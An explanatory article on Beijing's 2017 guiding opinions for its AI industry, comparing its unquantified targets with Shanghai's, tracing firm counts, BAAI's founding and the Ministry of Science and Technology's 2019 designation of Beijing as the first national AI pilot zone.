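# Beijing's 2017 guidance on the AI industry and its 2019 national AI pilot zone

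## National AI policy and Beijing's position in 2017

In December 2017 the city of Beijing published guiding opinions on using technological innovation to build up its artificial intelligence (AI) industry, with goals for 2020 (the 2017 guidance). In February 2019 China's Ministry of Science and Technology (the Ministry) backed the city as the country's first national new-generation AI innovation and development pilot zone (the pilot zone). Both measures put a national AI plan of July 2017 into practice locally. The city set its own goals under that plan in the guidance, and the Ministry gave Beijing national standing as a place to try out AI policy through the pilot zone.

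### The national AI plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, signed the "New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan" (*新一代人工智能发展规划*, 2017) on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. The English title comes from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the work of a group of specialists on Chinese technology policy. The plan sets goals for three dates. By 2020, China was to keep pace with the world's most advanced countries in AI technology and its uses. By 2025, it was to achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory and lead the world in some technologies and applications. By 2030, it was to lead overall and be a main world centre of AI innovation. Each date also has two monetary targets, one for the "core" AI industry and one for the related industries that the core should help grow.

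| Year | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

These figures refer to the size of the industry, not to promised state spending, and the State Council defined neither "core" nor "related". Estimates of the industry's size in 2017 also differed. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) compares the 2020 target with an estimate of 15.2 billion yuan for 2017, which would mean a tenfold rise in three years. The Beijing Municipal Commission of Economy and Information Technology's white paper on the city's AI industry, *北京人工智能产业发展白皮书* (2018), cites a Chinese Institute of Electronics figure for 2017 of about $5.6 billion (roughly 37 billion yuan), which would mean only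 a fourfold rise.

The plan came with no budget. The State Council wanted the market to lead, with public money as a guide. Existing government investment funds could back AI projects, large firms and industry alliances should set up their own funds, and venture capital should supply much of the rest. To supervise the work, the State Council created a promotion office inside the Ministry and called for annual and mid-term reviews.

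In the plan, the State Council encouraged local governments to build AI industry clusters. It also proposed national AI innovation trials in areas with a good foundation, where officials would test reforms of institutions, regulation and training that other places could copy. Beijing's 2019 pilot zone closely fits that description. According to CSET's *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones* (2020), the Ministry later aimed to have about 20 such zones by 2023. The State Council also wanted AI industrial parks inside existing national high-tech zones, the best known of which was Beijing's Zhongguancun.

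The State Council's AI plan left most of the concrete steps open. State Council plans usually set a direction and leave central departments and local governments to work out the measures, as DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) explains with Beijing as its example. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set out its share of the measures in a three-year action plan in December 2017. That plan included some concrete metrics for the period to 2020, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018).

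How far the central government directed this is disputed. The political scientist Zeng (2020), in *China’s Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, argues that the provinces largely moved before the centre. He cites a tally by the research firm Yiou in which 14 provinces announced 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016, before the State Council had issued one. In his view, the centre kept its slogan vague so that local governments could fit their existing projects under it, and many relabelled old plans to win central support. The tally probably overstates how early the provinces were, since his own example from Guangdong is a plan for "intelligent manufacturing", a wider subject than AI, but his main point does not depend on the exact count. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, also place much of the responsibility for AI development on local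 governments, whose interests and capacities differ.

### Guiding opinions and the city bodies

Guiding opinions (*zhidao yijian*) are a common form of Chinese policy document, more specific than a national plan and less specific than a department's work programme. The government or the Communist Party issues them to set priorities and assign tasks within the administration, and departments then write the plans, rules and funding calls that affect firms directly. Guiding opinions are not law. The National People's Congress and its standing committee pass national laws, and Beijing's own people's congress can adopt local regulations that bind firms and residents. Guiding opinions carry no penalties of their own and give a company no subsidy that it could claim in court. The people's congress approves the budget separately each year.

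The 2017 guidance ranked high for a document of its kind because the city's Party committee and government issued it jointly. It was one of ten sets of guiding opinions on advanced industries. The Beijing Municipal Education Commission later drew up a plan for AI and education that cites both the national AI plan and the 2017 guidance as its basis. Such guidance normally takes effect through plans like this one.

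Three city bodies mattered most for AI. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission (the Commission), the local counterpart of the Ministry, was in charge of research policy and funding. The Beijing Municipal Commission of Economy and Information Technology (the Economy Commission, a bureau since late 2018) was the industry department, the local counterpart of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The administrative committee of Zhongguancun, the high-technology zone centred on Haidian District, wrote development plans and support policies for firms in the zone.

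These responsibilities overlapped. An AI chip start-up in Haidian might go to the Commission for a research grant, the Economy Commission for industrial support and the Zhongguancun committee for help as a tenant of the zone. The Economy Commission also had a role in research. It guided the founding of the Beijing Frontier International AI Research Institute, which was meant to bring together leading scientists and produce original results. Zeng describes four national agencies, including the Ministry and the industry ministry, competing for control of AI policy. There is no comparable evidence of conflict among the Beijing bodies.

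The Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024) also lists the Economy Bureau, the Commission and the Zhongguancun committee as co-authors. Its title echoes the national "AI+ Initiative", a programme to embed AI in every sector. Kong and Li (2026), in *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”*, trace the initiative to the central government's 2024 work report.

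### How many AI firms Beijing had

At a news conference on 26 December 2017, Xu Qiang, the Commission's director, said that Beijing had nearly 400 AI firms by September of that year, more than anywhere else in China, according to China Daily's *Beijing’s AI industry to reach advanced level by 2020* (2017). In the first nine months of 2017, the city received 51 AI investments worth 10.24 billion yuan ($1.56 billion), over half the national total and an average of about 200 million yuan each. Xu also said that Beijing had more than half of the country's key AI research institutes and over ten national key laboratories.

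Five months later the number of firms was far higher. The Economy Commission's white paper, written by a research group under the commission's guidance, reported that Beijing had 1,070 AI firms on 8 May 2018, 26% of the 4,040 nationwide. An association of angel investors in Zhongguancun compiled the figure from commercial databases and data from investment firms.

New firms cannot account for the difference. The firms in the white paper's chart of founding years add up to slightly more than 1,070, with none founded in 2018 and about 957 founded in 2016 or earlier. On this wider count, Beijing already had well over 900 AI firms in September 2017, when Xu's figure was nearly 400.

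The two counts almost certainly used different definitions of an AI firm. The white paper's appendix, which lists companies in selected fields, includes the search company Baidu and several developers of self-driving cars, but also makers of air purifiers, smart locks and commercial dishwashers, a vending machine operator and a self-service coffee business. China Daily printed no definition with Xu's number, so it is unclear what he left out. He may have counted firms with outside investors, because the white paper reports that 431 Beijing companies had received venture capital, a number close to his, but no source confirms this.

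The figures for Zhongguancun show the same jump. China Daily's *Zhongguancun aims to become China's leading AI player* (2017) reported that the zone had 250 AI firms and over 7,800 patents in November 2017. By April 2019, it had 1,084 "AI-related" firms, according to China Services Info's *Artificial intelligence industry* (2019). Some of that fourfold rise in a year and a half may be growth, but most of it looks like the result of a switch to the broader definition. Zeng cites a 2018 Deloitte report, according to which "90% or even 99%" of China's AI companies were not really AI companies. That range is too loose to treat as a measurement, but it does suggest how freely firms used the label when subsidies were on offer.

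Xu's investment figure is a more convincing sign of Beijing's lead, because funding rounds are easier to identify than AI firms. Even the broad count supports his main point, since the city had 26% of China's AI firms but 35% of those with venture funding. Many were very young. According to the white paper, about 57% were at or before their series A round, the first large round of venture investment, and 61% were in Haidian.

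The research group was less confident about the quality of the industry, and named four weaknesses:

- Original research was still far behind that of the United States, especially in basic theory such as advanced machine learning and brain-inspired computing.
- The city lacked high-end chips, key components and high-precision sensors, and so risked building applications on technology it did not own.
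- Senior talent was scarce, and few specialists had more than ten years' experience.
- Costs were high and other regions were competing. Household registration (the *hukou* permit that gives access to local public services), housing and schooling made it hard to keep skilled staff in Beijing.

The first three were national problems, and the State Council had admitted to much the same ones in its own plan a year earlier. High living costs and the loss of people to other cities were particular to Beijing. On the first problem, the white paper adds that Beijing's AI patents, which it counts at over 25,000, were mostly for applications of the technology, and that no Chinese company was among the 20 largest filers of American AI patents in 2017.

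### Rival regions and the Zhongguancun plan

Other regions had begun making AI policy before Beijing issued its guidance. Hangzhou and Hefei had AI policies before the State Council acted, according to an essay published by the British innovation foundation Nesta. Shanghai issued its plan on 14 November 2017, some weeks before Beijing's guidance, with 21 measures and a target of more than 100 billion yuan by 2020, according to China Daily's *Shanghai positions itself as nation's AI hub* (2017). Neighbouring Jiangsu province set the same sum as its 2020 target for AI-related industry. The Jiangsu Department of Industry and Information Technology counted about 360 firms with AI business there and revenue of some 23 billion yuan in 2017. That number of firms is not far below Xu's figure for Beijing, though the two counts may not be comparable.

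Local governments were offering tax breaks, cheap rent and subsidies to attract the same companies and the same few specialists, and their targets grew accordingly. The Nesta essay puts the combined local goals for core AI industry in 2020 at 429 billion yuan, while Zeng, counting 11 provincial-level governments, puts them at 344 billion. Both totals are more than twice the 150 billion yuan target in the State Council's national plan, and Zeng considers the local targets quite unrealistic.

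Beijing first entered this competition through the Zhongguancun zone, whose committee released an action plan for 2017 to 2020 at the end of September 2017 and a support policy on 24 November. By 2020 the zone was to have more than 500 AI firms, at least five of them leaders with international influence, and more than ten open platforms for research and development. China Daily's *Zhongguancun determined to develop AI industry* (2017) lists the technical priorities as chips and sensors, operating systems and basic software, core algorithms, system integration, and basic theory. The newspaper also called the plan China's first regional policy for the AI industry, which seems inconsistent with the earlier policies in Hangzhou and Hefei.

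Press reports give two versions of the plan's money target. That November article and Xinhua's *Zhongguancun releases plan to develop AI industry* (2017) both give over 500 billion yuan, while China Daily's *Zhongguancun* (2017), published a month earlier, gives over 50 billion. The smaller figure probably covers core AI industry and the larger one related industry, although a misprint is possible. Zeng's charts of provincial targets for 2020 show the same two figures for Beijing, with 50 billion yuan for core AI industry and 500 billion for related industry. His charts cover the city rather than the zone, but the goals that the white paper quotes from the city's 2017 guidance include no sum of money, so both numbers most likely come from the Zhongguancun plan.

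The best reading, which the national targets also support, is that the plan aimed for a core AI industry of over 50 billion yuan in Zhongguancun by 2020, with related industries of over 500 billion around it. Fifty billion is a third of the State Council's 2020 goal for the core industry in all of China, which is ambitious but possible for the country's strongest cluster, while 500 billion would have been more than three times that goal. This reading is inferred from secondary reports, not quoted from the plan.

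## The December 2017 guidance: its text, targets and drafting

Three months after the Zhongguancun committee released its plan, the city issued guidance for all of Beijing. The municipal news office presented it to the press on 26 December 2017 as one of ten documents, each for one industry. The other nine were for new-generation information technology, integrated circuits, medicine and health, intelligent equipment, environmental protection, new-energy and intelligent vehicles, new materials, software and information services, and science and technology services. A single notice, Jing Fa 2017 No. 27, covered all ten.

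### The ten industries and the move out of the capital

The notice was about building a *gaojingjian* (literally "high, refined and cutting-edge") economy. Beijing's statistics bureau and the Economy Commission defined the term in 2017 as a group of industries led by technology-intensive ones and supported by those with the best efficiency and returns.

At the same time, under a policy of "relieving Beijing of non-capital functions", the city was moving out activity that the capital did not need, including much ordinary manufacturing. Its new master plan also called for less industrial land. Zhang Boxu, the director of the Economy Commission, told the news conference that this did not conflict with promoting ten industries, according to an account posted by the University of Science and Technology Beijing. He said departing factories would free space that the new industries would use better.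 The city expected manufacturing to vacate about 37 square kilometres by 2020 and high-end manufacturing to take up about 9, a net cut of about 28.

Officials had chosen industries that matched national priorities and world trends, used few resources, and already had a strong base in Beijing. Existing businesses in other industries could stay if they did not use the polluting processes and equipment on the city's 2017 phase-out list. The city was preparing separate guidance for finance, culture and business services. It also wanted some of Zhongguancun's research and companies to expand into Xiongan, a new city planned in neighbouring Hebei province.

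AI suited this policy because most of it needs offices rather than factories. In December 2018 the city's Economy Bureau published a catalogue, *北京市十大高精尖产业登记指导目录（2018年版）* (2018), to help firms in the ten industries register. Six of its 210 entries cover AI: basic software, application software, systems, platform services, chip design and key components. Only key components involve manufacturing, and the city excluded the polluting stages of their production.

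AI firms are hard to count partly because officials, in the same catalogue, fitted AI into general codes of the national industry classification. A developer of AI applications has the same code as a developer of industrial software, and AI software for medicine comes under medicine and health.

### Goals and tasks

斯百德产业政策研究院 (2022), an industrial policy research institute, included a copy of the AI guidance in its January 2022 collection of AI policies. The copy is unofficial, but its goals and four tasks match those China Daily reported the day after the news conference.

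The city wanted its AI technology and applications as a whole to reach the world's advanced level by 2020, and some key technologies to lead the world. It also hoped for landmark results in basic theory and frontier technology, research leaders with international influence, and a group of distinctive, innovative companies. By the same date, Beijing was to become, at least in outline, an AI innovation centre with global influence, and AI was to become an important new source of growth for the city.

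The first task was to build an "innovation system", meaning research and the institutions that carry it out. The research topics include big-data intelligence, swarm intelligence, and brain-inspired and quantum computing, and largely repeat those of the national AI plan. The city had more ideas of its own on institutions. It invited foreign AI companies to open basic research institutes in Beijing, and offered to support well-known scientists, start-up teams and leading firms in founding "new-type" research institutions. BAAI, founded in November 2018, fits that description well.

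The second task was to build industrial clusters. The city wanted open-source platforms, operating systems and AI chips, along with products such as service robots, smart devices and intelligent driving systems. It gave four areas different roles.

| Area | Work planned there | Intended role |
|---|---|---|
| Zhongguancun Science City | Frontier research, international standards, a base for start-ups | Source of AI technology and home of innovative firms |
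| Future Science City | Demonstration projects that draw on the research of major companies | Lead area for putting research results to use |
| Huairou Science City | Basic theory and research across disciplines | Site of breakthroughs in basic research |
| Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area (Yizhuang) | Smart manufacturing, robots, logistics and intelligent driving | Front line of the AI industry |

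The wider Zhongguancun demonstration zone was to host an AI industrial park and "AI innovation trials". The phrase echoes the national AI plan and suggests that the city was already interested in becoming a pilot zone, but the guidance contains no application for national status or design for a trial.

The third task covered applications of AI. The city listed manufacturing, farming, logistics, finance, commerce and the home as fields for demonstration projects, and wanted AI in schools, hospitals and elderly care. It also planned to use AI in traffic management, environmental protection, public safety and emergency command.

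The fourth task, infrastructure, covered 5G networks, the industrial internet, networks for connected vehicles, an "energy internet" to match supply with demand, and computing centres. The city tied the computing centres to cooperation with Tianjin and Hebei.

Five supporting measures follow the tasks, covering coordination, law and policy, funding, talent, and the business environment. The city promised more public funding for basic research, and support for early-stage projects from its science and technology innovation fund. It encouraged leading companies and industry alliances to set up their own AI funds, and wanted to use public-private partnerships to bring in more private capital. The city attached no sums to these promises. On talent, it planned to recruit leading researchers together with their teams, train younger ones, and help universities set up AI degrees. The Education Commission's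 later plan for AI and education covered specialist training in more detail.

### Law, data, jobs and defence

The passages on the risks of AI are short. The city called for more research on law, ethics and social problems, and for a legal and ethical framework that would "safeguard" AI development. It named no department to write the framework and set no date. The wording shows that the framework was mainly meant to help the technology develop. Shanghai's AI document, issued two months earlier, has a similar sentence on ethics but adds a system for testing and certifying the safety of AI in public settings, which Beijing's guidance lacks.

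Data protection appears mainly as a condition for supplying data. In the passage on infrastructure, the city promised stronger data security and privacy protection so that data could support AI research and use. In the passage on law and policy, it planned a trial that would open public data to companies and residents for commercial use. The city addressed employment in one sentence at the very end, proposing to study how AI would change jobs and skills and to build a system of lifelong learning and job training.

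The guidance mentions exchange between civilian and military research in three places. A general principle favours moving research results in both directions and sharing resources. "Civil-military integration" is also on the list of fields for demonstration projects. The passage on industry ends with the clearest statement, that the city wanted to guide defence AI into civilian use and speed the adoption of AI in defence innovation. This intent is stated openly, but it is a small part of a text mostly about research, companies and city services, and it comes with no project, budget or military partner. The city had other channels for such work. The contents list of the Economy Bureau's *北京工业年鉴 2018* (2018), a yearbook covering 2017, has separate entries on civil-military industrial parks, projects and services.

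### Rules for testing self-driving cars

The guidance's most specific request on law and policy was for rules in fields where AI was close to use, and it gave intelligent driving and medical robots as examples. In the same month, the city issued trial guidance on road tests of automated vehicles, which set working rules where the AI guidance used general language. Because the two came out together, the road-test rules were part of the same policy effort rather than a result of the AI guidance.

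The city put its transport department in charge, with the traffic police and the Economy Commission as partners, and did not name the Commission. Experts in fields such as transport, cars, computing and law would assess applications. Cars with only driver aids, such as adaptive cruise control or lane keeping, did not count as automated.

A company that wanted to test on public roads had to meet these conditions, among others:

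- It was a legal entity registered in China, and had first covered a set distance and set scenarios on a closed track.
- It had accident insurance of at least 5 million yuan per vehicle, or a guarantee for that amount.
- Its test driver had at least three years' driving experience, no history of drink- or drug-driving, and could take over at any moment.
- The car had equipment to monitor the driver, warn of system failure, and record data from at least 90 seconds before a crash until the car stopped.

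Officials had 20 working days to reply, and a successful applicant then had 30 days to apply for temporary plates. Companies had to apply again after a major upgrade to the driving system. They also had to hand over data on accidents and on disengagements of the automated system.

The city kept to existing traffic law on liability. The test driver counted as the driver and bore legal responsibility, even with the automated system in control. The company had to submit driving data within 24 hours of an accident. If its car was wholly or partly at fault in a serious accident, the company lost its permission to test and had to return all its temporary plates and apply again. Because these rules relied on a person behind the wheel, they left open who would be responsible for a car with no driver.

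### How the targets compare with Shanghai's

Beijing aimed to lead the world in some AI technologies by 2020, five years before the State Council's target for China as a whole. The city had more than half of the country's key AI institutes, so it could reasonably expect to reach the goal first. A target five years earlier was still ambitious, given that the Economy Commission's white paper found a few months later that original research was far behind that of the United States.

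The guidance, however, gives no figures for output, number of firms or spending. Beijing also did not say which technologies should lead, how to measure a lead, or who would judge. Shanghai took nearly the opposite approach. The Shanghai government's gazette dates the city's AI document to 26 October 2017, so the press date of 14 November is probably when the public first saw it.

| Goal for 2020 | Beijing | Shanghai |
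|---|---|---|
| Level of technology | World's advanced level overall, some key technologies leading | World's advanced level in some fields |
| Size of key AI industries | No figure | Over 100 billion yuan |
| Application scenarios | No figure | About 60 |
| Demonstration projects | No figure | Over 100 |
| Innovation platforms | No figure | About 10 |
| Industrial clusters | No figure | About 5 |
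| Leading innovative firms | No figure | About 10 |

Shanghai also divided the money target among industries, with 30 billion yuan for intelligent driving and 20 billion each for robots, smart hardware, software and chips. These add up to 110 billion, in line with the headline figure. It was more cautious about technology, and expected to join the world's advanced ranks overall only by 2030. But it also called for research on "strong" and "super" AI (systems that would match or exceed human intelligence), neither of which Beijing's guidance mentions.

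An outsider could at least check Shanghai's targets by asking for the list of 60 "application scenarios" and comparing the output figure with later statistics. These numbers did not guarantee a sound plan, since Shanghai did not define an "application scenario" and officials with a quota of 60 can usually find 60. But Beijing's main goals cannot be checked even in this way, and almost any strong result in 2020 could have passed for success.

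Beijing's reasons for leaving numbers out of the 2017 guidance are unclear. The city may have seen no need for an output target because Zhongguancun, where many of its AI firms were, already had one. Officials may also have been wary of promising a large industry because the city's policy was to shrink its industrial land. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, and the city did not object to numbers in general. In a 2021 plan for the high-end industries, the Economy Bureau described AI as a hundred-billion-yuan-class cluster in 2020. The city's plan for the same industries up to 2030 opens with a table of targets, including an increase in their share of the city's economy from 34.6% in 2025 to 40%.

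### Coordination and drafting

To carry out the guidance, the city planned a coordination mechanism under the vice-mayor responsible for the field. Its four named members were the Commission, the Economy Commission, the Zhongguancun committee and the administrative committee of the Yizhuang development area. Other departments and the relevant district governments would also take part. The group was to settle major tasks, policies and problems, and to press departments to do their share. The guidance doesn't set a meeting schedule, require progress reports or divide tasks among the members, so it is hard to hold any one department to account for a particular goal.

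It is less certain who wrote the guidance. The Commission's authorship is an inference, because no public statement of who drafted it is known. For the national AI plan, by contrast, Li Meng, a vice-minister at the Ministry, told a briefing in July 2017 that the Ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Chinese Academy of Engineering had drafted it with other bodies, according to the State Council Information Office (2017). Several hundred experts had taken part.

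The best evidence that the Science and Technology Commission worked on the guidance is that its director, Xu Qiang, presented the AI figures at the news conference, although Zhang of the Economy Commission spoke for the package as a whole. Departments usually present the policies they have worked on. The guidance also lists research first among its tasks, and research was the Science and Technology Commission's responsibility.

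The Commission is listed first in the coordination mechanism, which is consistent with it having led but does not establish that it did. Chinese governments normally list science departments before industry departments, so the order may only be protocol. Shanghai, by contrast, listed its economy and information technology commission ahead of its science commission, a fairly clear sign that the former led there.

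The Economy Commission is the main alternative candidate that may have drafted the guidance. It published the white paper and the yearbook, which has an entry on the whole series of guidance documents. The yearbook's chapter on industries has separate entries for the guidance on intelligent equipment and on medicine, but none for AI. This would be consistent with another body having drafted the AI guidance, though several other industries in the package have no entry either.

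Most likely the Commission led the drafting of the AI text, with contributions from the Economy Commission and the Zhongguancun committee, while the Economy Commission coordinated the ten documents. The arrangements for the 2018 catalogue are consistent with this. The Economy Bureau, the Commission and the market regulator issued it jointly after working with 27 other bodies, and an office in the Economy Bureau coordinated them.

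## From the guidance to the pilot zone, 2018 and 2019

The December 2018 catalogue was one of the city's first tools for carrying out all ten guidance documents. The Economy Bureau and its partners made it an important basis for later policy on tax, finance, research, talent, land and planning. A company that fitted one of the six AI entries was therefore better placed to ask for help, although the catalogue itself granted none. District governments were to choose the products that suited them and avoid copying each other's projects.

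Some entries came with restrictions. Under cloud and big-data services, the city allowed only data centres with a power usage effectiveness below 1.4, meaning that their total electricity use had to be less than 1.4 times what their computers drew. It also barred data centres from the six central districts and the new administrative sub-centre. This fits the 2017 guidance's plan to develop computing centres together with Tianjin and Hebei.

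### The Zhiyuan plan

The city's main step on research had come six weeks before the catalogue. On 14 November 2018 it announced the Zhiyuan action plan (the name means roughly "source of intelligence") and opened BAAI the same day. The plan came under the guidance of the Ministry and the municipal government, according to Xinhua's *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018), a month after the central government had called for faster development of AI. DigiChina lists four jobs that Xu Qiang gave the plan:

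- build an open-source platform and promote open algorithms, using public data, programming frameworks and computing infrastructure
- set up a high-level joint laboratory for basic questions and collaborative research
- find, bring together and train leading AI specialists
- make Beijing a global hub through cooperation between companies, universities and institutes, and through international AI conferences

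In DigiChina's English version, the joint laboratory works on "core basic ethics questions", but "ethics" is probably a mistake for "theory". The news site Huanqiu (2019) describes the joint laboratories and related programmes as a way to solve core problems of basic theory. The Chinese words for theory (*lilun*) and ethics (*lunli*) are also easy to confuse.

Xinhua wrote that the city "issued" the plan, but DigiChina found no major public document for it and no specific goals, and concluded that outsiders would struggle to tell whether the plan had succeeded. The best evidence of the city's intentions is what it set up, above all BAAI.

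### Who founded BAAI

BAAI was a "new-type" research institution, a kind the 2017 guidance had offered to support. It operated under trial measures that the city issued for such institutions in 2018 (Jing Zheng Zi 2018 No. 1), according to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019). The city had already set up similar institutes for brain science and quantum information.

BAAI opened at a technology transfer convention, with the science minister, Wang Zhigang, and the mayor, Chen Jining, as witnesses. Deng (2018), in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy of Artificial*, reported for Peking University that Xu Qiang also attended. Huang Tiejun, who headed the university's computer science department, became the first dean. BAAI's members and backers included Peking University, Tsinghua University, Baidu, the phone maker Xiaomi, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok),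 the image-recognition company Megvii and the delivery company Meituan. DigiChina also lists the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Accounts differ on who founded the institute. A Beijing Daily article written about three years later and carried on the city's English website credits the Commission and Haidian District, while earlier accounts name other bodies.

| Account | Who set up BAAI |
|---|---|
| Xinhua | Beijing, as part of the Zhiyuan plan |
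| DigiChina | The Ministry and the city government, from a coalition of academic and business leaders |
| Deng | No founder named; the city and Haidian governments direct and support it |
| Beijing Daily | The Commission and Haidian District |

Most of these accounts are compatible, since the Commission is a department of the city government. They differ in substance only on the Ministry's role. The minister attended the opening, which shows national approval but does not make the Ministry a founder.

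In April 2019 Huanqiu reported that the Commission had given BAAI 340 million yuan (about $50 million) for 2018 and 2019, while Haidian had helped with offices and policies for attracting staff. Some of the money was probably still unspent, as 2019 had eight months to run. Still, the funding is the clearest evidence that the Commission carried out part of the 2017 guidance itself, and it gives an amount for support that the guidance had described only vaguely. Huanqiu gives no amount for the companies and universities.

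BAAI is separate from the Beijing Frontier International AI Research Institute, which was founded under the Economy Commission's guidance. The city's science and industry departments therefore each had an AI institute with a similar purpose. How the two divided the work is unclear.

### Scholars and joint laboratories

BAAI's largest early programme paid individual researchers. At its launch on 17 April 2019, the institute planned to support 100 scientists a year until 2021, giving each more than 500,000 yuan (about $74,800) a year, according to Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019). It is unclear how this was split between personal income and research funding. At that rate, the first 100 scholars would cost at least 50 million yuan a year, well within the Commission's funding.

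The programme had places for chief scientists, research project managers, established researchers and young scientists. BAAI gave them control over their technical approach, staff and spending, and tried out lump-sum grants in place of budgets with fixed categories. Huang said the aim was to find the best people and give them money they could use freely. DigiChina reports that scholars could choose any AI project except those on a "negative list", which BAAI did not publish.

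Recruitment fell behind the plan. BAAI had selected 69 scholars by the end of October 2019, according to Huanqiu, against a target of 100 for the year. In January 2020 DigiChina counted 65, 47 of them established experts and 18 rising ones, but it may have included only scholars whose names BAAI had announced. Four of the 65 worked in the private sector, so the programme mostly strengthened universities and public institutes, where Beijing was already strong. Two years later Beijing Daily reported 94 part-time scholars, far below the 300 expected from three full years at 100 a year, though some earlier scholars may have left by then.

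BAAI worked with companies mainly through joint laboratories. The first, with Megvii, studied image recognition. Unlike in most joint laboratories, the organisation that did the work would own all the results, even when BAAI paid for them. At the launch, Megvii's chief scientist presented Objects365, a dataset for training software to find everyday objects in pictures. It had more than 600,000 images and 10 million marked objects in 365 categories, and Megvii described it as the largest of its kind. By October BAAI had opened a second laboratory, with the online retailer JD.com, and planned to build 15 datasets over three years.

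The institute also took up the ethical framework that the 2017 guidance had called for. In May 2019 its centre for AI ethics and safety released the Beijing AI Principles, which cover the research, use and governance of AI. DigiChina describes them as among the first such guidelines from a body backed by the Chinese government. The principles were not binding, and DigiChina also called them "still vague".

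### The application and the Ministry's reply

Beijing became the first pilot zone three months after BAAI opened. The city government had applied in a letter numbered Jing Zheng Han 2019 No. 11. Such numbers normally restart each January, so the city probably sent the letter no more than seven weeks before the Ministry agreed on 20 February 2019. This quick reply suggests that the two sides had settled the matter beforehand. The Commission, as the Ministry's local counterpart, may well have prepared the application, but only the city government's name is on it.

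The Ministry's answer was a letter to the city government, numbered Guo Ke Han Gui 2019 No. 27. It gives the national AI plan as its basis, according to the English version, *Letter of the Ministry of Science and Technology on Supporting the Building* (2019). LexisNexis, a legal information service, summarises the letter in three points:

1. The Ministry supports Beijing in building the pilot zone.
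2. The zone should make full use of Beijing's talent and technology, and take a leading role at the high end of the field.
3. The zone should deepen institutional reform and create better conditions for AI innovation.

The Ministry also asked the city to organise more AI research, put more effort into original work and expand demonstration projects. It wanted internationally advanced results in theory, technology and applications, and hoped Beijing would become a global source of AI innovation. The zone was also meant to support the city's *gaojingjian* economy, which tied it to the industrial policy behind the 2017 guidance.

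These aims are nearly as general as those of the guidance. LexisNexis's summary of the letter mentions no money, numerical target or deadline, and no specific law or rule that Beijing could set aside. The summary may have left some of these out, but a legal news service would probably have reported a grant or an output target from the Ministry.

The Commission announced the zone on the day of the letter. It said the zone was meant to help find new ways to coordinate government, universities and industry, and to make Beijing a major source of AI theory, ideas and talent, according to Xinhua's *Beijing launches pilot zone for AI development* (2019). The zone would also have platforms for applying AI, and officials would use what they learned there to draft policies and regulations. This was closer to a policy trial than anything in LexisNexis's summary, but the Commission did not say which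 rules it wanted to test. The letter itself became public on 25 February, according to CSET.

In practice the zone and BAAI overlapped. Huang later described the institute's purpose as making Beijing a world source of AI ideas, basic theory, leading talent, business innovation and policy, which is almost what the Commission had said about the zone. DigiChina treats the zone as a project connected with the Zhiyuan plan. BAAI's early work is hard to credit to the zone because the Commission was funding the institute before the zone was set up.

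Vice-minister Li Meng spoke about the zone at BAAI's conference on 31 October 2019. He said its work had made "positive progress", but Huanqiu quotes no examples. He added, without naming a sum, that the Ministry would give Beijing more support with recruitment, basic research, shared technologies and service platforms. He wanted the city to move first but also steadily, and thought "strong" AI was still a long way off.

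### The national rules for pilot zones

The Ministry wrote general rules for pilot zones only after it had backed Beijing and Shanghai. It issued them on 29 August 2019 as the *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2019). The *Guidelines* define a pilot zone as an area for demonstrating AI technology, testing policies and running social experiments. A zone is usually a whole city, not a business park. The Ministry planned about 20 zones by 2023, including a few counties, and expected each to produce methods that other places could copy.

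A city that wanted to apply needed:

- universities with AI schools or institutes, strong research organisations and high-level AI teams
- a national innovation demonstration zone or high-tech zone, a core AI industry worth over 5 billion yuan and related industries worth over 20 billion
- data platforms, computing centres and good networks
- an AI plan of its own, clear funding and policy support, a special AI fund, and an office or mechanism to promote AI

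Beijing would have met most of these conditions easily. It had the universities, Zhongguancun, the 2017 guidance and the coordination mechanism planned in it. The industry threshold was low for a city of its size, only a tenth of the 50 billion yuan that Zhongguancun apparently hoped to reach by 2020. It is less certain that Beijing had the special fund. The city had a general science and technology innovation fund, but in April 2019, two months after the designation, Huanqiu reported that the city was still going to create a BAAI fund for AI start-ups.

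The Ministry gave the zones four tasks. Beijing's guidance already included two of them, which were to demonstrate AI in fields from farming to elderly care and to build networks, computing centres and open platforms. A third task, running policy trials, went further than the guidance and could cover data access and protection, intellectual property, security management, tax, social security, the recruitment of specialists and international cooperation. The Ministry did not suspend any national law in the zones, so a city could test its own policies but would presumably still need permission from the responsible body for anything that conflicted with national law.

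The social experiments were the newest part. The Ministry wanted long-term, multidisciplinary studies of how AI affected the behaviour of people and organisations, the structure of employment, and incomes. In this area, the national rules went considerably further than the city's guidance.

A city had to submit a construction plan with goals and measures, which a panel of experts would examine before the Ministry decided. Each zone then had to send the Ministry a work summary by the end of each year. The Ministry would evaluate the zones "in due course", but it set no scoring system and no penalty for poor performance, and it did not require the summaries to be published. It offered support through "policies and resources" and told local governments to put in more of their own money.

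Beijing applied before these rules existed, so it did not have to go through this procedure, and it is unclear whether its application included a comparable plan. The guidelines make no exception for existing zones, so the annual summary requirement presumably applied to Beijing from December 2019.

On 29 September 2020 the Ministry replaced the rules with a revised version, the *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2020). It kept the three kinds of trial and the goal of about 20 zones. The main change in the definition was that zones should concentrate on solving major problems in AI science and in bringing the technology to market. The Ministry also wanted them to bring research, industry and finance together and explore ways to build a "smart society".

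### Beijing and the later zones

In its letters to the cities, the Ministry named the strengths each city should build on. CSET collected these strengths for the first 11 zones, including the following four.

| Zone | Date of approval | Strengths named by the Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 20 February 2019 | Leading research institutes, many experts |
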